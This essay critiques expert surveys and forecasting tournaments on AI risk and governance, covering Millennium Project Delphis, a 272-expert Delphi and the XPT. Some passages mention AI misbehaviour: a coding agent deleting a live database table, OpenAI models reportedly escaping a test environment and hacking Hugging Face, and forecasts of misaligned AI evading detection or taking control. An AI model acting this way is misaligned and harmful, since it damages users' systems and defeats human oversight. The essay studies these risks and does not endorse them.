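The Millennium Project is a think tank that studies the future through a worldwide network of branches. It began its AGI study by collecting opinions, which it published in *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023). The steering committee wrote 22 questions and chose 55 experts and thought leaders from the United States, China, Britain, Canada, the EU and Russia. Some gave interviews, some wrote answers, and for others the staff collected statements from the internet. Sam Altman's answers, for example, come from YouTube and OpenAI's blog. The staff also included some text from ChatGPT.

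The answers varied widely, for example on how international agreements could prevent an AGI arms race. Ben Goertzel, who runs the AI network SingularityNET, thought countries would sign treaties and then ignore them. Yudong Yang of Alibaba's research institute wanted the UN General Assembly to authorise a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. An anonymous former OECD specialist called for monitoring so reliable that every country could be sure the others weren't cheating.

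These answers suggest a possible crux. If inspectors could detect every violation, Goertzel might view treaties more favorably, or he might still think that governments would want AGI too much to care about being caught. The project didn't ask him. This phase collected useful opinions, but the experts didn't have to respond to one another and did not do so.

### A Delphi without rounds

The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) describes the second phase, in which panellists exchanged views through a real-time Delphi. This format replaces the separate rounds with a website that stays open for weeks. Panellists log in, rate items and type their reasons. The software adds each answer to the group's results straight away, and other panellists can read the comments when they visit. Panellists can return and change their answers until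 the organisers close the site. Some versions also flag an answer that is far from the rest and prompt the panellist to justify it.

Theodore Gordon and Adam Pease described real-time Delphi in 2006, after the American military research agency DARPA had paid for a quicker way to collect judgements in tactical situations. The method is quicker than a conventional Delphi. SHERPA's three-round Delphi took about a year, while the AGI panel, which used the real-time method, ran from 15 November to 31 December 2023.

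Panellists can also reply to each other without waiting for the monitors to write a summary. When one member of the AGI panel warned that superintelligent AI might emerge by stealth and evade detection, another answered that this was why someone should watch for early signs. Another panellist doubted that regulators could be impartial and mentioned that others had already made the point, so at least some panellists were reading the comments.

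A drawback of the real-time Delphi is that panellists don't all see the same arguments. Someone who logs in on the first day finds almost no comments, while someone who arrives on the last day finds more than six weeks of them. If the early visitor never returns, they won't see any objections to what they wrote. In a conventional Delphi, everyone gets the same summary before answering again, and the rounds leave a record of what each person thought before hearing from the others. A real-time Delphi leaves that record only if the organisers save the earlier versions of each answer.

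The Millennium Project doesn't report how many panellists came back or how many changed a rating, so readers can't tell whether the arguments had any effect. One proposed rule was that an AGI should respect Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics. A panellist objected that Asimov wrote the laws as a plot device and repeatedly showed how badly they worked. Still, 60% of those who rated the rule gave it 9 or 10 out of 10. They may have rated it before the objection appeared, or read the objection and not been persuaded.

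### What the AGI panel rated

The Millennium Project recruited its panel through its branches and contacts, seeking politicians, lawyers, diplomats, futurists and ethicists as well as AGI experts. It also posted an invitation on its website with an access code that anyone could use. 338 people from 65 countries signed in and 229 answered at least one question, though the project's current summary, *Future AI* (2026), describes a survey of 335 people. About 39% of participants came from Europe and 3% from Africa. The list of participants includes the AI researcher Stuart Russell, two science fiction authors and six people affiliated with the project or its Mexican branch.

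Panellists rated 41 possible rules. 75% gave a 9 or 10 to a rule that an AGI must not be able to disable its off-switch or prevent human intervention, the highest share for any rule, and 74% did so for a rule that it must always identify itself as AI. Requiring developers to prove safety before getting a licence received a 9 or 10 from 57%, as did requiring compliance with a possible UN convention. Only 39% gave a 9 or 10 to national licensing itself.

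The project published only these top shares, without the number of people who rated each rule. The other 61% might have given licensing an 8 or a 1. The comments show that panellists also used the scale in different ways. One panellist called two proposals sound but gave them 8s, doubting that the UN could carry them out. In another comment, a panellist reported giving monitoring for superintelligence a 10 mostly because a high score would make discussion of it more likely.

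Most of the questions also assumed that the institutions they described should exist. They asked what a UN agency should require when it certified national licences, not whether there should be an agency or licences. A panellist who opposed both could only give low ratings, which don't appear in the results, or object in the comments, as several did. One trusted private competition more than public regulation and asked who would regulate the regulators. Another argued that compulsory registration would drive developers underground, and proposed offering developers early access to the best chips if they agreed to monitoring.

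The Millennium Project writes in its summary that most of the panel agreed AGI governance must be both global and national, but none of the rating questions covered this. It also turns nearly all the rules into recommendations, including one that an AGI should be self-reflective and compassionate, which only 29% of respondents gave the top rating.

The project gave fuller results for five models of global governance, which between 179 and 190 people rated for effectiveness.

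| Model | High or very high | 50/50 | Low or very low |
|---|---|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies and others, assisted by narrow AI systems | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| A UN AGI agency, with some tasks left to existing UN and trade bodies | 46% | 29% | 24% |
| Decentralised AGI that nobody owns | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| The most powerful chips in a few internationally supervised centres | 42% | 23% | 36% |
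| A UN AI agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 41% | 33% | 26% |

The UN agency and decentralised AGI are nearly opposite models, but 85 panellists rated the first as highly effective and 84 the second. These ratings could come from two opposing groups, or from largely the same people rating every model generously. A count of the panellists who rated both models highly would show which, but the project didn't publish one.

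"Effective" is also a strange word to apply to decentralised AGI, which is more a possible development than a policy. Several panellists commented that it would probably happen anyway, so they may have been rating how likely it was rather than how effective it would be. The question named SingularityNET as an example, although its chief executive had been one of the 55 experts in the first phase.

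### Why the panels seem to disagree about regulation

An expert might think governments should license powerful AI but doubt that they ever will. On SHERPA's scales, this expert might give licensing 5 for desirability, 3 for feasibility and 1 for probability, for an average of 3, well below what the shortlist required. If the Millennium Project asked whether a licence should require proof of safety, the same expert might well answer 10. These answers would contribute to a low score for regulation in SHERPA's study but register as strong support for strict rules in the Millennium Project's.

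The choice of panelists could have produced the same contrast. SHERPA recruited partly from the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which had written ethics guidelines and so had some reason to favor guidelines. The Millennium Project's open invitation was likely to attract people who already thought AGI needed governing. The two panels also considered different subjects. Someone could consistently want better education to deal with the misuse of personal data and a treaty to deal with AGI, so the panels need not disagree at all.

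SHERPA's results give some reason to think that the choice of question affected the answers. The researchers invited the same list of people both times but changed the question, and regulation went from the most popular proposal to the lowest-rated group. However, 41 people answered the first time and 26 the second, and it is not known how many answered both times, so a change in respondents could also explain the shift.

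The Millennium Project's results are harder to interpret, because its panel answered only one set of questions. The project asked panellists for demographic details and knew where many of them worked. It could have compared AI researchers with futurists, or its own network with people who had found the survey online, but it published no such comparison. Neither project directly asked its panel whether governments should regulate AI by law.

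## The 272-expert Delphi on 24 AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi, held in the autumn of 2025, in which 272 experts assessed the harm that AI might do by 2030. The core team of five works at MIT's FutureTech research group and the University of Queensland. The researchers asked for probabilities, showed panellists one another's reasons before they answered again, and put the data online with a long selection of rationales. None of the panels on European rules, AI ethics or AGI did all three. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but the researchers say that the bank did not influence the analysis.

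### Who took part

The researchers recruited panellists by emailing people in a database of conference attendees, authors and referrals, asking participants to nominate colleagues, posting a self-nomination form, and approaching professional networks. They could track responses only to the emails and the colleagues' nominations. Of the 826 people invited in those two ways, 163 (20%) completed the survey, which suggests that about two in five of the 272 panellists came through the form or the networks. Panellists needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research on AI risk or governance.

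Panellists came from 37 countries, but 79% of those who gave a region were in North America or Europe, and only two were in Africa. Nearly half of those who named an employer worked at universities. Twelve worked in government and nine at frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models. Of the 272 panellists, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

The 24 risks came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. They range from fraud and loss of privacy to AI-designed weapons and AI systems that pursue their own goals. Panellists rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Many defined their expertise broadly, and on average each panellist claimed to know about eight of the 24 risks.

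### Spreading 100 points over five levels of harm

For each risk, panellists divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was between 2025 and 2030. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, three of which appear in this table.

| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
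| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

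If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, panellists had to use the highest level that applied, according to MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*. They did the exercise twice, once for each of two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

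The researchers also used the points to calculate a weighted average, the expected severity, on a scale from 1 to 5. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of a panellist who assigns 10 points to minor harm, 45 to substantial, 30 to severe and 15 to catastrophic. The expected severity is 0.10 × 2 + 0.45 × 3 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.15 × 5 = 3.5, which is close to the panel's highest average for any risk.

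A score of 3.5 is less alarming than it looks, because even a small amount of harm rules out the lowest levels of the scale. One death anywhere in the world in five years rules out "minor", and a loss of $10,000 rules out "negligible". One panellist pointed out that a single lawyer who files a brief with invented citations could cause a loss that large. Anyone who read the scale literally had to put most of their points on the top three levels for almost every risk. The points for catastrophic harm are more informative than the score.

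Panellists also rated, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 sectors of the economy were to each risk, and how responsible each kind of actor was for addressing it. A panellist who answered every question for eight risks entered about 300 numbers.

### What the panellists learned from one another

Before rounds two and three, panellists received histograms of the panel's ratings and the full text of the anonymous comments, with a summary above the comments. An AI model wrote the summary of the comments on misalignment (AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones). Linstone and Turoff's warning about bad summaries applies here too, but panellists could check this summary against the comments below it.

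The rationales show that some panellists read the comments and responded. One had rated education's vulnerability to risks from interacting AI systems as minimal, but changed the rating to high and credited other experts' comments. Another rejected the majority's view that regulators bear a lot of responsibility for addressing AI fraud. The panellist compared this to calling judges responsible for crimes, arguing that a regulator's job is to hold someone else responsible.

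Saeri and colleagues don't report how far the ratings moved between rounds, so it isn't clear how common such changes were. The survey also pre-filled each panellist's previous answers, which saved typing but made it easiest to leave them unchanged.

### The risks the panel considered most severe

Under business as usual, the panel's average estimate for each of 18 of the 24 risks was at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. The table shows the five with the highest expected severity.

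| Risk | Expected severity | Chance of catastrophic harm (95% confidence interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

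"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-replication, whether people or AI systems use them. "Competitive dynamics" is the pressure on companies and countries racing one another to release unsafe systems. The five severity scores are nearly tied, so their order means little. False information is on the list even though the panel gave misalignment a higher chance of being catastrophic, about 17%. Expected severity also includes points for the middle severity levels, where false information presumably scored high.

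Pragmatic mitigations lowered the expected severity of every risk by 0.36 to 0.53 points. Five risks still had a chance of catastrophic harm above 10%: the three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). The chance of catastrophic harm remained at least 5% for all 24 risks. The figure for environmental harm is based on answers from at most 34 people.

Panellists knew that only one scenario included extra safety efforts, so lower scores in that scenario were to be expected. The size of the drop is harder to interpret. One panellist noticed their own estimates shifting by about five points and wondered how much of that was a bias towards round numbers. The biggest drops were for risks with high starting scores, which Saeri and colleagues acknowledge had more room to fall.

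The panel judged AI users and "affected stakeholders", such as members of the public, to be the most vulnerable, with median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. It judged companies that supply data and computing power to be among the least vulnerable. It rated companies that develop general-purpose AI as most responsible for addressing the risks, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies. Of the 14 sectors, the panel considered information, finance and national security the most exposed.

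Few panellists belonged to the groups they held most responsible. A panel with more people from AI companies might have put more of the responsibility on the businesses that deploy the models, as some panellists did. One compared AI developers to knife makers, who can't prevent stabbings without making knives blunt.

### Agreement at the ends of the scale

In their methods section, Saeri and colleagues define consensus on vulnerability and responsibility as at least 90% of answers falling within one point of the median and more than 60% falling exactly on it. A supplement gives the second figure as 50%, and their chart captions include only the first condition.

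The researchers report that the panel reached consensus on 81% of the combinations of actor and risk with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". They conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable and disagree about moderate cases.

The threshold itself may explain part of this pattern. A median of 5 requires at least half the panel to have answered 5, which nearly meets the second condition. A median of 3 can come from a panel split between high and low ratings, with few people answering 3. If the researchers applied only the first condition, the threshold would be easier to meet at a median of 3, because "within one point" covers three answers around 3 and only two around 5. The gap between 81% and 14% would then be more impressive.

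Saeri and colleagues set no consensus threshold for severity. They reasonably argue that standard thresholds don't suit answers in which each person spreads points over several levels. But their charts show the average distribution of points for each risk, and an average can't show whether the panel was split. They do say that experts "diverge sharply" on how likely catastrophic harm is, especially for misalignment, dangerous capabilities, power centralisation and AI welfare, which have no historical record.

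The confidence intervals allow a rough estimate of how sharply. An interval from 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities describes uncertainty about the average, and most individual answers may lie outside it. With about 100 to 120 raters, an interval that wide implies a standard deviation of roughly 25 percentage points:

SD ≈ (half the width of the interval) × √n ÷ 1.96

A panel in which 43% of people gave catastrophic harm 50 points and everyone else gave it none would have an average of 21.5% and about the same standard deviation. The real answers were surely more varied, but many panellists must have answered well below 21.5% and a minority far above it.

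Panellists divided 100 points among levels of harm instead of choosing one, so a figure of 21.5% for catastrophic harm means that they gave it an average of 21.5 points. The average is easy to misread on the project's website, where MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, an online tool for exploring the data, describes its bars as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic".

### Facts, values and definitions

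Saeri and colleagues consider the panel's disputes about vulnerability largely factual, since better evidence could show who is exposed to a risk. They see the disputes about responsibility as largely about values, because these depend on questions such as where legal liability should fall. They suggest that adversarial collaboration might resolve disagreements that the Delphi could not.

The rationales don't fit this distinction very well, though it is useful for a policymaker deciding whether to commission more research. Some disputes about vulnerability were about the meaning of the word, which the survey defined as a mixture of exposure to a risk and sensitivity to the harm. One panellist thought users would suffer from attacks on AI systems but weren't exposed to them, because attackers target the companies that build and run those systems. Most of the panel rated users as highly vulnerable.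 The two sides could agree on all the facts about who attacks whom and who gets hurt, and still rate users differently.

Many disputes about responsibility, however, were partly factual. The survey's definition of responsibility combined an actor's obligation to address a risk, its ability to do so and its causal role in the harm. Only obligation is clearly a question of values. One panellist wanted developers of general-purpose AI to bear less responsibility for polluting the information ecosystem, arguing that other experts overestimated what developers could technically do about it. Another held cloud companies highly responsible for biased AI because they set the price of tools that detect bias. Researchers could investigate both claims. Separate ratings for obligation, ability and causal role would have shown which of the three the panel disagreed about, and Saeri and colleagues list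 the single rating among the study's limitations.

### What panellists disagreed about on misalignment

Of the 272 panellists, 125 claimed expertise in misalignment. On average, they put the chance that it would cause catastrophic harm at about 17% under business as usual and 9% with pragmatic mitigations. Their rationales show several disagreements behind these averages.

Some panellists doubted that the risk existed. One thought that no AI tool was yet advanced enough to create its own goals, and that any company with such a system in its lab was unlikely to release it. The AI-written summary included another sceptical argument, that harm comes from the human values built into a model and "not because AI has its own goals".

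A panellist quoted this part of the summary and objected to it, citing a story from social media about a coding agent that deleted a table in a company's live database while working through its list of subtasks. The agent didn't need humanlike desires to do that, only a subtask that conflicted with what its users wanted. The damage may have been only a few thousand dollars, but the same mistake with airline passenger records would cause mayhem.

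This part of the dispute is about the word "goal", and the objector has the stronger case. The survey's definition explicitly included misaligned behaviour that designers introduce by accident, so a panellist could give the risk a high rating without believing that machines have desires.

Other panellists disagreed about the future. One extrapolated from benchmark results and expected that by 2030 AI models would complete software tasks that take a human engineer 40 to 80 hours. A misaligned model with that ability could carry out long, sophisticated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and this panellist thought its misalignment would probably go unnoticed at first. Another expected a growing number of narrow AI systems, each pursuing a goal such as profit or user engagement, to cause many smaller harms. On that view, more of the points belong in the middle of the scale.

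If AI systems stopped improving at long tasks, the panellist who feared cyberattacks would presumably worry less. The one who expected many small failures might not, since much weaker systems could cause those. Progress on long tasks therefore looks like a crux for only the first panellist, but the researchers didn't ask what would change either person's mind.

Panellists also had different mitigations in mind. The one who feared cyberattacks attributed much of the expected reduction in risk to slower AI progress and to rules requiring AI companies to adopt basic internal security. Someone quoted in the summary expected current approaches to reduce the risk only "by a relatively small amount". Saeri and colleagues kept their description of the mitigations short because they feared that details such as a percentage of GDP would anchor the answers. They accept that experts may have imagined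 different policies as a result. The fall from 17% to 9% therefore doesn't show what any particular policy would achieve.

The panel finished in November 2025, before OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) connected that incident with the study. The incident is evidence that such systems can do harm even when companies haven't released them. A sceptic could reply that the models were only pursuing a task that people had given them.

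### AI welfare and a question with two meanings

One item was "AI welfare and rights", which the survey defined as ethical considerations about the treatment of potentially sentient AI systems. None of the ten kinds of harm on the scale covered harm to AI systems, and the instructions were to use the column for human and civil rights and "adjust for AI systems where appropriate". The list of potentially vulnerable actors also left out AI systems.

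Forty-eight self-described experts responded to the item, and some interpreted it differently. One was more than 99.999% sure that there was no risk, but added that if people did build systems capable of suffering, doing so might instantly cause far more suffering than factory farming ever has. Another also thought that current AI designs very probably had no welfare to protect, but rated the harm to people instead. This panellist expected people who wrongly believed that AI systems had feelings to make bad decisions, and thought catastrophic decisions were reasonably likely in the 2030s.

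These two panellists seem to agree about current AI systems. But one had a reason to put almost every point on "negligible", while the other had a reason to put many points on higher categories. Readers who saw only the ratings might conclude that the panellists disagreed about whether AI can suffer.

The vulnerability ratings had the same problem. A panellist who had published on the subject rated only the developers of general-purpose AI as vulnerable, because they would have to take responsibility for creating conscious beings. That is far from the survey's definition of vulnerability, but it's hard to say what a better answer would have been.

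Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main charts and warned readers not to treat its low ratings as a sign that experts consider it unimportant. But they still included it when they reported that all 24 risks have at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm. It would have been better to ask two questions, one about harm to AI systems if they can suffer, and another about harm to people who are wrong about whether AI systems can suffer.

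### A million deaths or $100 billion

The most serious objection to the headline results is that the definition of catastrophic harm covers outcomes of very different severity. A loss of $100 billion, about $12 for each person alive, counts as level 5, and so do a million deaths and human extinction. A 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm could therefore mean that the panel expects a very expensive series of cyberattacks, or that it thinks there is a real chance of mass death.

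One panellist showed how easily ordinary economic change could reach the threshold. If a million software engineers each lost a year's work at a salary of $100,000, the lost wages would come to $100 billion. The panellist called this "catastrophic harm" by the survey's definition, even though society as a whole might be flourishing. The survey didn't tell panellists whether to subtract benefits from losses.

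Some panellists also seem to have added up losses over the whole five years. Several rationales mention a catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year, which isn't on the scale but is one fifth of $100 billion. In one of them, the panellist argued that AI-assisted financial scams already exceed that amount. Anyone who reasoned this way would have considered catastrophic harm from fraud close to certain, whereas someone with identical expectations about fraud who pictured a single disaster would have given it a few points at most.

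Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold for "catastrophic" losses at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after six experts tested the survey, because some risks already cost more than $10 billion each year. The change left a gap in the scale, since "severe" losses still ended at $10 billion. A panellist who expected losses between the two figures asked which level to choose.

The researchers discuss most of these problems. They say that comparing 24 very different risks requires a single scale, and that they used the best one they could find. They concede that the harms grouped at the same level aren't equally severe. A permanent authoritarian regime, for example, might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They think agreeing on a better scale would take a separate Delphi. A simpler remedy would have been to ask panellists which kind of harm they had in mind when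 they gave points to level 5.

People who repeat the results tend to leave out the financial part of the definition. Axios reported a one-in-five chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do harm on a scale that "could kill millions", but the panel never estimated the chance of millions of deaths separately. The University of Queensland's press release, *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), was more careful and listed deaths, financial losses and the collapse of democracy as alternatives.

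Saeri and colleagues go further than their data allow when they argue that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". The two frameworks they cite are American guidelines on dam safety. An article from the MIT Sloan School of Management similarly describes the catastrophic risks as "far above standard tolerability thresholds". But Saeri and colleagues caution in a footnote that the probabilities summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated against real-world frequencies. Comparing the risks with dam-safety thresholds requires an estimate of how often people will die, which the panel's averages don't provide.

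### Are the experts too worried?

People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried about it than other experts. Panellists also rated only the risks they claimed to know about, and people who study a risk probably chose it because it seemed important to them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They chose specialists because they doubted that generalist forecasters could distinguish between 24 technical risks.

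All 272 panellists, whatever their expertise, chose the three risks that most concerned them from the full list, which gives a limited check on whether specialists exaggerated the severity of the risks they rated. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%, and both were also near the top for severity. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but only twentieth for severity, so specialists in overreliance evidently didn't exaggerate its severity compared with the other risks. These choices can't show whether the whole panel was too pessimistic, because everyone on it had agreed to take part in a study of AI risk.

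Outside forecasts are a better test. Saeri and colleagues say their results are consistent "within an order of magnitude" with a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether AI would cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. That standard is loose enough to make 2% consistent with 20%. They also note that forecasting tournaments, which used much stricter definitions of catastrophe, produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Because the definitions differ so much, neither comparison shows how far, if at all, the panel's estimates are too high.

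### One disaster in several categories

The 24 categories overlap. If an AI model helped a terrorist make a biological weapon, the deaths would count under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". A panellist might also blame competition between AI companies for the model's early release, and weak regulation for allowing it. According to the paper's supplement, the taxonomy was designed to avoid overlap, but according to the main text, the categories do overlap in practice.

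Panellists differed in how they rated risks that lead to other harms. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of being catastrophic because it leads to other harms, such as unsafe deployment. Another gave lack of transparency a low rating, reasoning that it did little harm by itself and that other categories already covered its consequences. Burnham, in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, quotes study co-author Peter Slattery calling competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". The high ranking of competitive dynamics may therefore reflect harms that the panel also counted elsewhere.

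For the same reason, it would be a mistake to add the 24 probabilities together or multiply them as if they were independent. Saeri and colleagues warn that they never asked for the probability of at least one catastrophe. They kept the broad categories because finer ones would have lengthened an already long survey.

Little published criticism has come from outside the project, perhaps because many of the people best placed to write it are among the paper's 188 authors. One exception is Vasco Grilo's comment on the announcement by Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*. Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all causes of harm instead of only AI. If they would change little, AI may just have become associated with dangers that existed anyway.

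One panellist, discussing AI systems that work less well for some groups, asked whether to count all the harm or only the difference from a world without the technology. A hospital might, for example, use a biased AI tool in place of an even more biased human procedure. Fraud and environmental damage would also be enormous problems without AI. The survey doesn't settle the question, and panellists who counted all the harm would have given higher ratings than those who counted only the difference.

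### Comparing the ratings with American policy

The main use of the data so far is *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), four of whose eight authors had also worked on the Delphi. It compared the panel's ratings of 14 sectors with 684 AI-specific documents from the US federal government, including laws, proposed laws and executive orders. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had already classified the documents by the risks and sectors they covered and how much detail they gave.

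For each risk and sector, the researchers calculated a gap:

gap = (v − 1) ÷ 4 − s

Here v is the sector's vulnerability rating from 1 to 5, and s is the share of documents mentioning the risk that also mention the sector. The panel rated finance as extremely vulnerable to fraud. If that means v is 5, the first part of the formula equals 1. Only 20% of the documents that mention fraud also mention finance, so s is 0.2 and the gap would be 0.8.

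Finance had the widest overall gap of any sector. The panel's median rating of its vulnerability was 5 for 17 of the 24 risks, but for each broad type of risk, fewer than 30% of the relevant documents mention finance. When Hung and colleagues also accounted for how much detail the documents gave, finance and health care had the widest gaps. Public administration, which the panel considered less vulnerable, appeared in 392 of the 684 documents.

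The formula almost always produces a gap. A sector rated 5 would have no gap only if every document about the risk mentioned that sector. Hung and colleagues therefore use the results to rank sectors, not to measure how much regulation is missing. They also point out that their archive mostly excludes general laws. American banks must follow many rules against fraud that never mention AI. A wide gap for finance therefore gives officials a reason to check whether existing rules cover what AI can now do, but it doesn't show that the sector lacks regulation.

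The comparison uses some of the Delphi's firmest results. Panellists largely agreed that finance was highly vulnerable, and the vulnerability ratings don't depend on what counts as a catastrophe. But Hung and colleagues also included the ratings for AI welfare, which Saeri and colleagues had left out of their charts because panellists interpreted the question inconsistently. No federal document in the archive mentions AI welfare, so the item increases every sector's overall gap. Hung and colleagues noticed this and also published results without it.

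## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Researchers affiliated with the Forecasting Research Institute, an American group that studies how to improve forecasts, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. They paid participants partly for accuracy and defined a catastrophe by deaths alone. The 272-expert Delphi, a later exercise, offered no reward for accuracy and counted a large enough financial loss as a catastrophe. Ezra Karger and colleagues published the XPT forecasts in 2023, in a working paper of more than 750 pages, and in 2025 the institute scored the first questions to have known answers.

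Karger, an economist and one of the institute's research directors, explained the motive for the tournament in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, had published a table in a book with his personal estimates of the risks to humanity from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other sources. Many people cited the table, but it recorded only one person's views, so Karger and the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock wanted comparable numbers from many people.

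### Recruitment, teams and pay

Slightly more than half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions. The others were experts on AI (about 30 of them), biological threats, nuclear war and other dangers. In their call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* (2022), the organisers asked for people who had studied existential risks "formally or informally". Volunteers had to commit at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks and would earn $2,000 to $10,000, depending on their engagement and accuracy.

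The organisers spent about six months defining terms. In the AI questions, a catastrophe meant that AI killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that it left fewer than 5,000 people alive. Neither definition covers a future in which AI takes permanent control but most people survive, which many people who worry about AI would also consider a disaster.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams in which superforecasters and experts discussed the questions in comment threads and revised their answers. Team members didn't have to agree on a number. Each team wrote a rationale that summarised the main arguments for higher and lower forecasts.

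The organisers could score forecasts about the near future by comparing them with events. For dates after 2030, they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants gave their own forecasts and were scored on how well they predicted those of the other superforecasters and experts. Someone who put the chance of extinction from AI at 20% but correctly predicted that the typical superforecaster would say 0.4% and the typical expert 3% would score higher than someone who put it at 0.4% and assumed that the experts agreed.

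Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports some evidence that people with high reciprocal scores also make accurate short-term forecasts. Nobody knows whether the same holds for forecasts about 2100. In the XPT, people with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of the AI experts, which was only five people, had a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. Superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and they may have done so because they already knew one another's opinions. Hadshar notes that they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

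The organisers also gave prizes for good rationales and paid bonuses to people who both wrote persuasive ones and predicted other participants' forecasts well. According to Hadshar, a participant's own forecast for 2100 didn't affect their score, so people could earn money by persuading others about extinction but not by revising their own forecast.

### What a Delphi panel does differently

XPT participants mostly used anonymous usernames, so, as in a Delphi, teammates couldn't defer to a famous name or a job title. But each username stayed attached to everything its owner wrote. Teammates could therefore see when someone gave up a forecast they had argued for, whereas a Delphi panellist can change an answer in private. One participant wondered afterwards whether strong team identities had made both sides more stubborn.

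The two methods also differ in who reads which reasons. In a Delphi panel, all participants receive the same summary from the monitors. XPT participants held their discussions within teams and wrote the summaries themselves, so the quality of the arguments each person read depended on their teammates. This gives the monitors less power, but it doesn't guarantee a good summary. One team's reasons for a lower forecast included a scenario in which an AI cools the planet to suit its computers and makes it uninhabitable for people. Hadshar had to move this to the reasons for a higher forecast.

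Delphi studies generally don't reward panellists for persuading others, but the tournament did. Paying for persuasion could encourage clever rhetoric, so the organisers asked for explanations that would change other people's views "in the right direction". They can check the direction for a question about 2024, but for 2100 they had to rely on reciprocal scoring, which shows only whether someone understands what the other participants think.

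### Forecasts of catastrophe and extinction

Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The table gives each group's final median estimates of the risk from AI.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
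| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

A single median across all respondents would have hidden this split. It would probably also have been close to the superforecasters' figure, because 88 superforecasters answered the catastrophe question, compared with only 30 AI experts.

Forecasters who doubted extinction often argued in the team rationales that killing nearly everyone would be extremely difficult. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that about ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes. Another thought an AI would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers than to exterminate raccoons. Others replied that an advanced AI could invent technologies nobody has yet thought of, or might kill people as a side effect, for example by removing oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal corroding.

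The difficulty of killing everyone can't explain most of the gap between the groups. Remote villages make extinction less likely, but they have little effect on the chance that 10% of humanity dies. The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters', and their median for a catastrophe of that size was still nearly six times as high.

More of the disagreement seems to be about what would have to happen first. Some participants thought that AI couldn't reach human level without a fundamental breakthrough, and that experts had a long record of predicting it too early. Others pointed to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020 that could do simple arithmetic although nobody had programmed it to. Participants also disagreed about whether people would give AI control of anything dangerous. Sceptics expected governments to regulate AI and keep humans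 in charge of nuclear weapons, while worried participants expected armies and companies to hand over decisions to AI because it would be faster and more efficient. The rationales often attribute a point to "some team members", so readers can't tell how many people on each side relied on it.

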